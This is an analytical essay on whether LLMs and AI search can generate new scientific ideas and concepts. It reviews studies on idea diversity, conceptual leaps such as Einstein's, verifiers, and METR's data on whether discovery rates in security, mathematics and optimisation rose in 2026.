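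Both studies also depend on embeddings. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) points out that two ideas in different words may rely on the same scientific approach, so the distance between their embeddings can exaggerate how different they are. Conversely, an LLM tends to write all its ideas in one style, which could make them look more alike than they are.

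### Papers that adopt AI

Published papers seem to show the opposite. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed about 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024, of which about 700,000 used AI. Their measure of recombination gives a high score to papers that cite journals and conferences rarely cited together. Papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field on this measure, but only 5.0 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later papers reused.

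The type of adoption made a large difference:

| How the paper uses AI | Advantage in unusual combinations | Advantage in new phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Applies an existing AI tool | 19.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Adapts an AI model to its problem | 12.0 points | 10.2 points |

But adopting AI in this sense has little to do with asking an LLM for ideas. Ding and colleagues used titles and abstracts to identify papers that apply, adapt or develop AI methods, such as a neural network that sorts medical scans. Most of the period they studied was before ChatGPT. A biologist who got a hypothesis from a chatbot and tested it with ordinary methods would probably count as a non-adopter. Safari and Babaei (2026) draw the same distinction in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*. AI as a research method may let scientists analyse things they could not before, while LLMs for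 searching and writing may make it easier to repeat familiar ways of framing a problem.

The association also does not show that AI caused the novelty. A hospital team that applies a neural network to X-rays will cite computing conferences beside medical journals, which counts as an unusual combination even if the team's question is routine. Teams that adopt AI may also have been more adventurous to begin with. Ding and colleagues adjusted for field, year, length of the reference list or abstract, and size of the collaboration, but they could not adjust for how adventurous the teams were. Their result for new phrases depends on these adjustments, since before adjustment papers without AI were slightly more likely to introduce one.

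Other studies of AI tools have found different effects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites Hao and colleagues, who found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrowing in the range of topics scientists study. It also cites Hill and Stein, who found that after DeepMind introduced AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins with previously unknown shapes relative to those with known shapes. The results may differ because AlphaFold2 supplied missing data for neglected proteins, whereas most AI tools work best where data is already plentiful.

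Bazzichi and colleagues also built an economic model in which AI makes it easier for firms to combine distant ideas but speeds up their rivals. Under some conditions, firms combine more distant ideas at first as they automate more of their research, but past a certain point they return to safer combinations of closely related ideas, because a rival would soon overtake a radical invention. In this model, research can become narrower even if the AI is good at connecting distant ideas.

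### Hiding part of the problem

One proposed remedy is to give the model less information. A detailed description of a task makes the usual methods for that task more probable, so separate attempts converge on them. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, borrowed their title from a theory of creativity that Donald Campbell published in 1960. Their system works in five steps:

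1. An LLM condenses the description of the task into a summary that reveals only part of it.
2. Another LLM reads the summary, searches for a paper that might inspire it and proposes an idea.
3. An LLM reads the full description and turns the idea into a program.
4. A screening model, which has trained on earlier proposals for the same task and their scores, ranks the new programs, and the system discards the lower half.
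5. The system runs the remaining programs and scores them.

Xu and colleagues calculate the creativity of an idea as

(1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

where *p* is the probability that the same model would propose the idea again, *u* is how well it works in a test and *v* is how strongly existing knowledge suggested that it would work. An obvious idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.8 scores 0.09. An odd one that works less well, with *p* = 0.05, *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2, scores 0.38.

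They tested five LLMs on 12 tasks in biology, neuroscience, machine learning and spacecraft trajectories. For the best 1% of proposals, creativity averaged 0.462 with the full description and 0.530 with the partial one. Test performance also rose, from 0.524 to 0.571, but that gap is about the size of the statistical error. Five researchers judged 150 successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how hard it was to foresee that each proposal would work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Proposals from partial descriptions scored 3.64, and those from a rival method, which asks the model to reason by analogy, scored 2.97.

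When the researchers added both parts of the method to an existing search system, the final score rose on all five tasks. The central idea of the best program for finding anomalies in data came from the theory of superconductors. This program scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the search system alone and 0.491 for the best standard method.

The screening step discards half the proposals while keeping 82% of the top 5%, but the researchers trained the screening model on 40,733 proposals they had already tested on the same 12 tasks. That is about 3,400 per task, more than twice the 1,600 proposals generated in each search it shortened. Collecting this much data is practical when a test is a short program, but not when it takes months in a laboratory. Hiding information needs no such data, so it is more likely than screening to be useful in experimental science.

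### Looking where nobody is placed to look

A second remedy takes the choice of direction away from the LLM altogether. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, look for ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to have. They tried this on 16,068 papers about LLMs:

1. An LLM breaks each paper into short statements of method. A program groups similar statements into 273 "idea atoms", the building blocks that recur across papers.
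2. One small model learns which atoms tend to appear in the same paper, and so scores whether a new combination is coherent.
3. A second small model learns from the publications of 39,791 authors, and scores how close a combination lies to the work of some group of them.
4. A program scores all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and picks those that are coherent but far from every group.
5. An LLM writes up each chosen set as a research idea.

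They compared 300 ideas from this method with 300 from each of several others. Their main measure estimates how many distinct ideas each set of 300 amounts to. Two ideas count as near-duplicates if they share at least two of their three atoms.

| Source of the 300 ideas | Distinct ideas | Ideas with a near-duplicate | Average expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 300 separate requests | 56.5 | 96.3% | 4.03 |
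| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 300 separate requests | 97.4 | 94.0% | 3.68 |
| Claude, one request for all 300 | 197.9 | 81.7% | – |
| Gemini, one request for all 300 | 182.7 | 94.0% | – |
| The new method | 225.2 | 51.3% | 4.03 |
| Random sets of atoms | 250.4 | 8.0% | 3.75 |

Much of the improvement is possible without a new method. When Claude wrote all 300 ideas in one answer, it could see and avoid what it had already proposed, and the number of distinct ideas more than tripled. This agrees with the calculation above, in which most of the waste comes from repeatedly drawing the same ten ideas.

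The random sets were the most varied, so variety alone is a poor goal. Still, the experts rated them higher than Gemini's ideas. The experts saw only ten ideas from each source, too few to detect small differences, and the LLM that wrote up the ideas may have made even arbitrary combinations sound reasonable.

In a tougher test, an automated system refined the same ideas, ran small experiments and wrote reports. When an LLM judge compared the reports, the new method came first, slightly ahead of Claude, and the random ideas came last by a wide margin. Claude's range of topics narrowed further at this stage. Only two of its ten ideas had been about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its ten final reports were. None of the new method's reports were.

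Artiles and colleagues also tried to predict future research. They rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave about 1.14 million possible combinations, and selected the top 10,000. When they ranked by coherence alone, the selection included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as chance would give. But most of the 762 had already appeared in an earlier paper, and the selection included only 29 of the 1,411 combinations that had not. Giving some weight to distance from existing authors raised this to 40, about three times as many as chance would give, but giving it very heavy weight reduced the number to zero.

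So the method can find some new combinations before people publish them, but these 40 were only one in 250 of its selections. One year is too short to judge directions chosen because nobody is about to take them. The evidence also comes from one field, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

The method has a further risk outside machine learning. Its second model cannot distinguish a combination that nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid because it is dangerous. In a field such as virology, a search for neglected ideas could produce dangerous ones. Artiles and colleagues therefore recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone uses the method in such a field.

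## Can search within existing concepts produce new ones?

Artiles and colleagues looked for neglected research ideas with a method that can combine 273 building blocks in millions of ways but cannot add a new block. Any search has this limit because it covers only what its language can state, and great discoveries have often changed the language. For example, a chemist who listed every possible chain of carbon atoms would never have found benzene's ring.

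Ross King's group built the robot scientist Adam, which chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes but stated its hypotheses in a logical language that people had written for it. Most scientific AI since then has also started with a fixed way of representing its inputs and outputs. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King writes that building a machine that can change its own language and invent concepts its designers never specified is a "central challenge that remains unresolved".

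Attempts date back to the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's program AM began with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets. It altered their definitions and kept the ones that its rules rated as interesting. It arrived at numbers and then at primes, but eventually stopped producing good ideas. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language of its definitions. A small edit to a short Lisp definition often gives another sensible mathematical concept. In a subject whose concepts are not short programs, the same edits would mostly have produced nonsense.

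### What a definition adds

In mathematics, the objection has a good logical reply. Within a fixed formal system, a definition is only an abbreviation. "Prime", for example, is short for "whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself". Replacing the word with the longer phrase throughout a proof leaves a valid proof. So a new definition never makes it possible to prove a statement in the old vocabulary that was unprovable before. Logicians call such an addition conservative. The network of provable statements that Barkeshli and colleagues describe therefore already contains, in the basic vocabulary, every theorem about every concept that mathematicians will define in the next century.

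This holds only if the definition is just an abbreviation. Someone who writes "let q be the largest prime" also assumes that a largest prime exists. None does, so they can derive a contradiction, and from that they can prove any statement.

The reply is correct, but it ignores length. Consider these definitions:

d₁ = x + x

d₂ = d₁ + d₁

d₃ = d₂ + d₂

and so on up to d₂₀. Each line has five symbols, so all twenty lines take 100. Without the abbreviations, d₁ contains two copies of x, d₂ contains four and d₂₀ contains 1,048,576, with a plus sign between each pair of neighbours. That is more than two million symbols. Another twenty lines would take it past two trillion, and after a hundred lines no computer could store the result. A careful writer could avoid the expansion by giving each partial sum a temporary name, but that is a definition under another description.

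Lemmas save space in the same way, because a proof can cite a lemma many times after proving it once. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas but only enormous ones without them. Along such a family, the length of the shortest lemma-free proof grows roughly like 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with nearly 20,000 digits. This limit applies to every possible lemma-free proof, so a better search method cannot avoid it.

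A search with no new concepts can therefore reach every theorem in principle, but very few in practice. Suppose a program can search proofs of up to 20 steps. If a new concept packs fifty old steps into one, theorems that used to need 1,000 steps come within range. These theorems were always in the search space, contrary to what critics claim, but the critics are right that a program that can't find new concepts will never reach most of them.

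### When a new concept is worth looking for

Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, treats this as a question of how to spend computation. A solver can keep searching with the concepts it has, or it can first look for a new one. Looking is worthwhile if

cost of finding the concept + cost of solving with it < cost of solving without it.

The solver does not know beforehand how much work any of these will take. Aenugu suggests that it should watch for a bottleneck, a long stretch in which extra work brings hardly any progress. John Napier, who published his logarithms in 1614, complained that long multiplications were tedious and prone to error. His tables let people replace each multiplication with an addition.

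Most concepts are worth finding only if they are reused. Napier spent about twenty years on logarithms, which would not have been worthwhile for a single multiplication. If finding a concept takes 10 million attempts and using it shortens the search for each proof by 1 million, it reduces the total number of attempts only when it is used for at least eleven theorems. Most systems in this field work on one theorem at a time, so they would gain little from finding such a concept.

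Aenugu also argues that human weaknesses help, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once and so have to group them. A million items in nested groups of ten need only six levels, and finding one takes at most 60 comparisons. A machine that can handle the million directly has less need to group them. The enormous Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like the work of a system without that need. But machines have limits too, because computing costs money, and developers can reward brevity, as DeepMind did when FunSearch favoured short code.

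### When the language itself has to grow

Unlike an abbreviation, a new axiom can make statements provable that were not provable before. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is provable in set theory but not in Peano arithmetic. New quantities and laws in physics also enlarge the system they are added to.

Max Planck's work in 1900 is a standard example. According to classical physics, an oscillator at temperature T has an average energy of kT, where k is a constant, whatever its frequency. Planck supposed that an oscillator of frequency ν can exchange energy only in portions of size hν, where h was a new constant of nature. Its average energy is then

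hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1).

When hν is ten times kT, Planck's law gives about 1/2,200 of the classical value. Rewording classical physics could not have produced this result, because classical physics does not include Planck's constant, h, and contradicts the result.

A program can introduce a new quantity. BACON, which Herbert Simon and others built to rediscover scientific laws, searched numerical data for constant ratios and products. A later version, BACON.4, could also postulate hidden properties of objects. Suppose one battery drives currents of 6, 3 and 2 amps through three different wires, and a second battery drives 12, 6 and 4. The program can assign 6, 3 and 2 to the wires and 1 and 2 to the batteries, so that each current is the product of two numbers. If a third battery then drives 9 amps through the first wire, the program predicts 4.5 and 3 for the others. The wire's number is what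 physicists call its conductance, which was not in the data. However, people had supplied the rule for when to postulate a hidden property.

An LLM can express far more than BACON could, since it can write anything that people can publish. Einstein's 1915 paper on gravity is a text, and a model trained only on earlier texts would give it some probability, however tiny. The new theory is therefore in the LLM's search space, and the remaining doubts are whether the model's prior makes it findable and whether there would be a way to recognise it.

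### Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, thinks a language model's prior will not enable search to find new concepts. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram that Einstein drew for his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952. In the diagram, an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, logic leads from the axioms to testable statements, and the statements are tested against experience. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

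Zahavy then asks what kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He considers three, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

1. Induction infers a rule from many cases. But the data gave no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that gravitational and inertial mass are equal to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to reduce.
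2. Deduction draws consequences from axioms, so it cannot supply the axioms.
3. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof who does not feel his own weight, and a physicist in an accelerating box in space who sees dropped objects fall. He concluded that, locally, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. This is the equivalence principle.

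Zahavy thinks Einstein reached his idea by simulating a bodily experience, while LLMs have only words about such experiences. He proposes giving AI an interactive simulated world in which it could, for example, cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

Once somebody has the equivalence principle, its consequences can be calculated. Light takes about 10⁻⁸ seconds to cross a box 3 metres wide. If the box accelerates upwards at the rate at which objects fall on Earth, its floor moves 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres closer to the light in that time, so the light seems to drop. By the equivalence principle, gravity must bend light by the same amount. The drop is less than a third of the width of a proton, and no laboratory could have detected it. Zahavy is right that the theory came before most of its evidence.

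Zahavy concedes that an LLM could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might have done it faster than he did. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, then rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging fields. It took two years to find the mistake. Zahavy suggests that a program could have tried dropping different assumptions. He lists seven requirements that the two men placed on the theory, so there would be only 128 combinations to try.

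Zahavy's claim that there was no error signal is harder to accept. Einstein, by his own account, was troubled by a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in electromagnetic theory, effects spread through a field at the speed of light. Zahavy grants that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could have flagged this kind of contradiction. So there was a signal, in the texts rather than the measurements. But a program would have lacked a reason to spend eight years on this conflict rather than another.

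### Does the jump need a body?

Several replies dispute the claim about bodily experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Planck introduced his portions of energy for mathematical reasons, without imagining falling bodies, because classical theory predicted that a hot object would emit infinite energy. They also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, from special relativity and quantum theory. Feynman's route shows that the equations can be reached without imagining a lift, although he already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and Einstein could not have taken the same route in 1915 because quantum field theory did not yet exist.

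Planck had more to go on than Balani and Panda suggest when they write that there was no dataset to compress. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just measured heat radiation at long wavelengths and found that the accepted formula failed there. In October 1900 Planck combined an expression that worked at one end of the spectrum with one that worked at the other, and the resulting formula fitted the data. Over the next two months he looked for assumptions that would produce it. This order of events is more encouraging for search than a sudden leap would be. Programs are good at fitting formulas, and the fitted formula gave Planck an exact target to work backwards from, though the assumption he needed was still a very strange one.

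Their explanation is that a system abandons its rules only when being wrong harms it, and that an LLM with fixed weights suffers no such harm. Planck's description of his step as "an act of desperation" fits this explanation. But the argument is about a model that answers without feedback. In a search with a verifier, the verifier removes wrong candidates, so the search selects against error even if errors don't harm the model.

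*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) points out that a single documented case can refute a universal "cannot" but would not show how often such cases occur. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that the jump is not a single capacity and describes four routes to new mathematics. Zahavy restricts the bodily part of his argument to the physical sciences, so the mathematical results of 2026 are not direct evidence against it.

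Laboratory successes also don't show that LLMs can go beyond existing concepts. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls this limit debatable now that experiments have confirmed some of the hypotheses of Google's co-scientist. But these hypotheses used existing terms, such as a known compound and a known cancer. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that LLMs can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does, but denies that they can invent a cause for which there are no words yet.

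*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to measure part of the jump. It divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two, which are abandoning a default answer when the problem's constraints rule it out and finding the correct one. The tests covered fourteen models and 259 problems. On the main type of problem, three commercial models gave the default in 106 of 108 calls where it was right, and a correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls where it was not. So these models are not stuck with the most familiar answer. However, the researchers wrote the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should meet. The experiment does not test that step.

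### New, good, or both

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a related complaint in a talk for the SAIR Foundation, which promotes AI in science. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he said that much of generative AI fits an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good.

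Sutton argues that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. A model on its own produces variants but can't evaluate them, so a good new idea "flickers away and is lost". With a test, such as a proof checker or a check that a program runs, he thinks the system becomes capable of "true creativity and true discovery". He gives AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code as examples. Sutton therefore supports the argument from search, as long as there is a verifier.

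A concept is much harder to verify than a proof, because a definition is neither true nor false and Lean accepts any well-formed one, even if it is useless.

Physics has the same difficulty. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel. Einstein's special relativity dropped the ether and changed the meaning of time instead. The two theories came to share the same equations, so a verifier that compared predictions with measurements would have scored them equally. Physicists preferred Einstein's because it was simpler and, later, because it led to general relativity. A search would have needed to credit special relativity for leading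 to a theory that was still ten years away.

Good predictions can hide the lack of a concept. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would work out the law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each planetary system, all of them wrong, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that draws on a feature in Nature. Mullainathan wants the scores for such systems to include how simple a theory is and how much it explains. The model learned from orbits, not text, so the result bears only indirectly on LLMs.

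### Models that have read only old books

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, proposed testing this directly by training an AI on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that did this would count as artificial general intelligence.

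Testing Zahavy's claim would require a cut-off around 1906, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and a model with a 1911 cut-off could read it. That model would still have to see that gravity is curvature and find the equations, but Zahavy already thinks an LLM could do much of that.

Two projects have built models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum theory or relativity. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It never built on this, and mostly it imitated the style of old physics books. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment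 about a lift, and it still got nowhere. The model is probably too weak in general for its failure to be evidence about whether models can jump to new concepts.

The second project is talkie, by Nick Levine and colleagues. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Keeping later knowledge out was difficult because archives misdate documents and digitised collections contain mistakes. The model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. One stray paragraph from after 1915 would be enough to spoil a test on general relativity.

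Even with clean data, a model trained only on text from before 1911 will be weaker than the leading models, which train on trillions of tokens, because far less text than that survives from the period. The leading models can't take the test fairly because their training data includes Einstein's work. Better training methods could narrow the gap, but a failure today is weak evidence about what current LLMs can do.

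Developers could also tune a system for a target that everyone knows. *The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes that they first submit their design and training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and supply only the knowledge that came before it.

### Arriving at zero

Aenugu describes a smaller experiment in which Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on ordinary language, could arrive at the concept of zero. The model could not create the concept by itself, but it learned it quickly from a few examples.

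Critics would predict this result, since the model learned a concept more easily than it invented one, but people show the same pattern. Greek mathematicians did advanced geometry without treating zero as a number, and the earliest known rules for calculating with it were written by the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta in 628. Children now learn it from examples before they are seven. GPT-2 is also tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody can repeat the experiment on a current model without first removing zero from its training data.

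### New constructions in AI proofs

The best evidence that AI systems can go beyond existing concepts comes from mathematicians who have read the systems' proofs. Most strikingly, Dana Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new construction. Mullainathan, who doubts that today's models can infer general laws from sparse data, called the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance. According to Zhang Jiaxin, he said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions and had not relied on brute force, though it was still combining ideas from the literature.

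A construction is a particular object made from existing definitions for one proof, whereas a concept like "group" is a kind of object that mathematicians go on using for problems its inventor never considered. Nobody has yet pointed to an AI-made definition that mathematicians have used in this way.

Some scientists doubt that such search will produce new concepts. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "the adjacent possible" for everything one step from current knowledge. They think AI is superb at exploring it, and that most published research does nothing else, but that only people create new spaces of possibilities. They describe this difference more than they argue for it, and they don't consider what happens when small steps accumulate. Each new definition changes what is adjacent, so a long chain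 of modest changes can end far from where it began. If Daniel Litt is right that much of mathematics advances by shallow generalisation, some famous concepts may have arisen this way, perhaps including the group, which Galois used before anybody had defined it.

### What would settle it

If a model trained only on text up to 1906 produced the equivalence principle without being told about the lift thought experiment, it would refute Zahavy's claim. A failure would support his claim only if the same model could do the rest, such as deriving the field equations when given the principle. Otherwise the model might have failed because it was weak in general, not because it couldn't make the jump.

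The evidence would be easier to collect in mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues list ten criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself. These include proposing new definitions as well as theorems, selecting the few that are interesting, giving reasons for the choice, and continuing to make discoveries as it adds its own results to what it knows. The machine must go beyond the knowledge it started with, but not beyond human knowledge. A system could therefore show the ability by reinventing the concept of a group from a library that had never contained it.

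The harder test is whether other people use the concept. Mathlib records which definitions each theorem relies on, so we could count how many later theorems on unrelated problems depend on a definition that an AI introduced. If that number stayed near zero for years while AI systems kept proving famous theorems, critics would have a strong case that search uses existing concepts well but rarely produces new ones. It is too early to apply this test, since the Unique Games proof is two months old. Galois's ideas about groups, written down before his death in 1832, were not published until 1846.

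## Has the rate of discovery risen?

If the argument from search is right, findings should come faster even if LLMs never invent a concept. Testing this means counting all the findings in a field, whoever made them, and checking whether the total has begun to grow faster. A list of AI successes isn't enough, because it leaves out what people were already finding without AI.

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for a rise in the rate of discovery in a research note of 14 August 2026. They used AI agents to collect dated series of public discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of a known algorithm. They audited the results but warn that mistakes probably remain. In each series they looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might start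 to show. Because they count every discovery, their data also include those where AI helped but the discoverer never mentioned it.

The method can't show what caused a change, and it easily misses changes in series with few events. If a field averages one result every two years and its rate doubles, the chance that it produces nothing in the next seven and a half months is still slightly above 50%.

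### Software vulnerabilities

The sharpest rise is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. The OpenSSL project, whose library encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. The table compares OpenSSL with three other sources, including cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate, compared with 2025 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 |
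|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 18 |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

The marks probably understate AI's part. Another 9 of the OpenSSL finds came from people with links to AI firms, whose methods METR could not verify. Without these and the 18 marked finds, there were still 12 in seven months, more than three times the 2025 rate. Either some finders used AI without mentioning it, or people searched harder by older methods, perhaps because they feared what attackers with AI would find. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more security updates as AI helped defenders find more problems.

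Severe flaws have generally increased less than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The number exploited may catch up, since attackers often take months or years to use a flaw. cURL is an exception, as its flaws above the lowest severity grade rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 by late June.

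Some of the surge may be temporary. Suppose a program contains 200 flaws that a new tool could find, and the tool finds half of those remaining each year. It will find 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third, although it works just as well throughout. Unless programmers add new flaws as fast as the tool finds old ones, the number found each year will jump and then fall.

### Mathematics

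In August METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated but that the evidence was weak. The best evidence came from lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. One is Ben Green's list of 100 problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in the first seven and a half months of 2026, two of them by AI, if solving half of a two-part problem counts as solving it. At the old rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in nine.

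The Erdős problems are more numerous, but the dates of their solutions are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Thomas Bloom's website cites for it, although Bloom warns against using his site to measure how quickly people solve problems. The reconstructed rate rises in 2026, but it also rises in 2024, before any AI system could have contributed much. METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise, so a similar one in 2026 would not by itself be evidence of AI's effect.

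When METR's series ended in August, only one of the seven Millennium problems had a solution, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. Solutions to two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, followed in the autumn, within eleven weeks of each other. Both are also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems, as is the Jacobian conjecture. People had solved four of Smale's problems by the end of 2025, or one every seven years, and AI helped solve these three in 2026. If solutions still arrived at random at the old rate, a year with three or more would come about once in 2,300 years. The lists are too short to measure the new rate, but it is no longer reasonable to doubt that it is higher.

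These counts may overstate the rise in mathematics as a whole, because AI companies have a reason to aim at famous problems. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had no solution credited to AI by August, and its problems had recently been solved more slowly than before 2010. But the lists also miss a great deal, and neither the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture nor the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would add to any of the counts.

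The most extreme forecast that METR quotes came from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected 1,000 or more proved conjectures a month from August and at least a million by the end of the year. Starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have to grow more than fivefold every month to reach that total. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of results, which is a lot by any earlier standard but far fewer than that growth would require.

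### Counting papers

Mathematicians post most new work on arXiv, a free server for papers that referees have not yet reviewed. They posted 377 combinatorics papers in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368, and 743 in July. If each paper contained about as much new mathematics as before, output in combinatorics would have roughly doubled in six months.

But LLMs also make papers much easier to write. Results that once seemed too minor to publish, like the solutions that DeepMind's researchers suspected people had found and never published, may now be worth writing up. Such a paper adds to the public record, but the mathematics in it may be years old. Some of the new papers will also contain wrong proofs or rediscoveries, and nobody has separated these from the rest. The doubling shows that mathematicians, or their software, are producing more text and probably attempting more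 problems.

Most other fields have not had such a jump. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found that output in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had more than quadrupled in recent years. In other fields, growth in the number of papers had sped up only slightly on average, and only recently, even though the share of papers mentioning LLMs had risen from zero to a large fraction. Scientists evidently took up LLMs, at least as a subject, well before their total output changed much.

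### Optimisation

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series that track how well algorithms perform. This is surprising because people can score algorithms automatically and LLMs write code well. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small LLM to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. METR's earlier note *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The contest matters beyond its leaderboard because developers of large models have adopted Muon, a training method from the third record. AI agents had set five records by August, but these account for a fairly small share of the gain. The pace picked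 up in September 2025 after a slow spring and summer, so there is no clean break in January. Contestants may also have used AI earlier without crediting it.

Stockfish, a chess program, is a better test because its volunteers measure it constantly. Every new version plays 20,000 games against the same older opponent on the same machine. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. A player with a 50-point lead scores about 57%, rather than the 50% expected between equals. An LLM is credited in only one change to the program, a July 2026 patch that made it 0.6% faster, and the yearly gain has not risen.

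The matrix-multiplication exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. When the number of rows doubles, the schoolbook method takes 2³ = 8 times as many steps, and the best known method takes about 2^2.371, or 5.2 times as many, once the tables are large enough. The best exponent fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. People have improved it six times since 2010, lowering it by only 0.0024 in total. AI has found better ways to multiply tables of particular sizes, but it has not lowered the exponent.

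We can infer little about 2026 from this last series, however. At a rate of six improvements in about fourteen years, we should expect no improvement in seven and a half months three times out of four. The speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, is published once a year, so its series stops in 2025. The Hutter Prize, for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, has had no new record since October 2023. Stockfish and nanoGPT have enough data for a doubling to show within months, so METR's negative finding depends mostly on them.

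### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR offers four possible explanations without choosing between them: people may spend more on AI in some fields, some fields may be harder for LLMs, companies may keep findings secret, and some data may be too poor to show a change.

Spending probably explains part of the surge in vulnerabilities found. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them with its Mythos Preview model. Spending explains the weak results in optimisation less well. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, remarked that people had spent a great many tokens on nanoGPT and got little from it. The August theorems also cost only about $200 each in tokens. Nobody has published the total spent in each field, so this explanation cannot be tested properly.

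Poor data explains why several of the optimisation series are silent, but it can't explain Stockfish.

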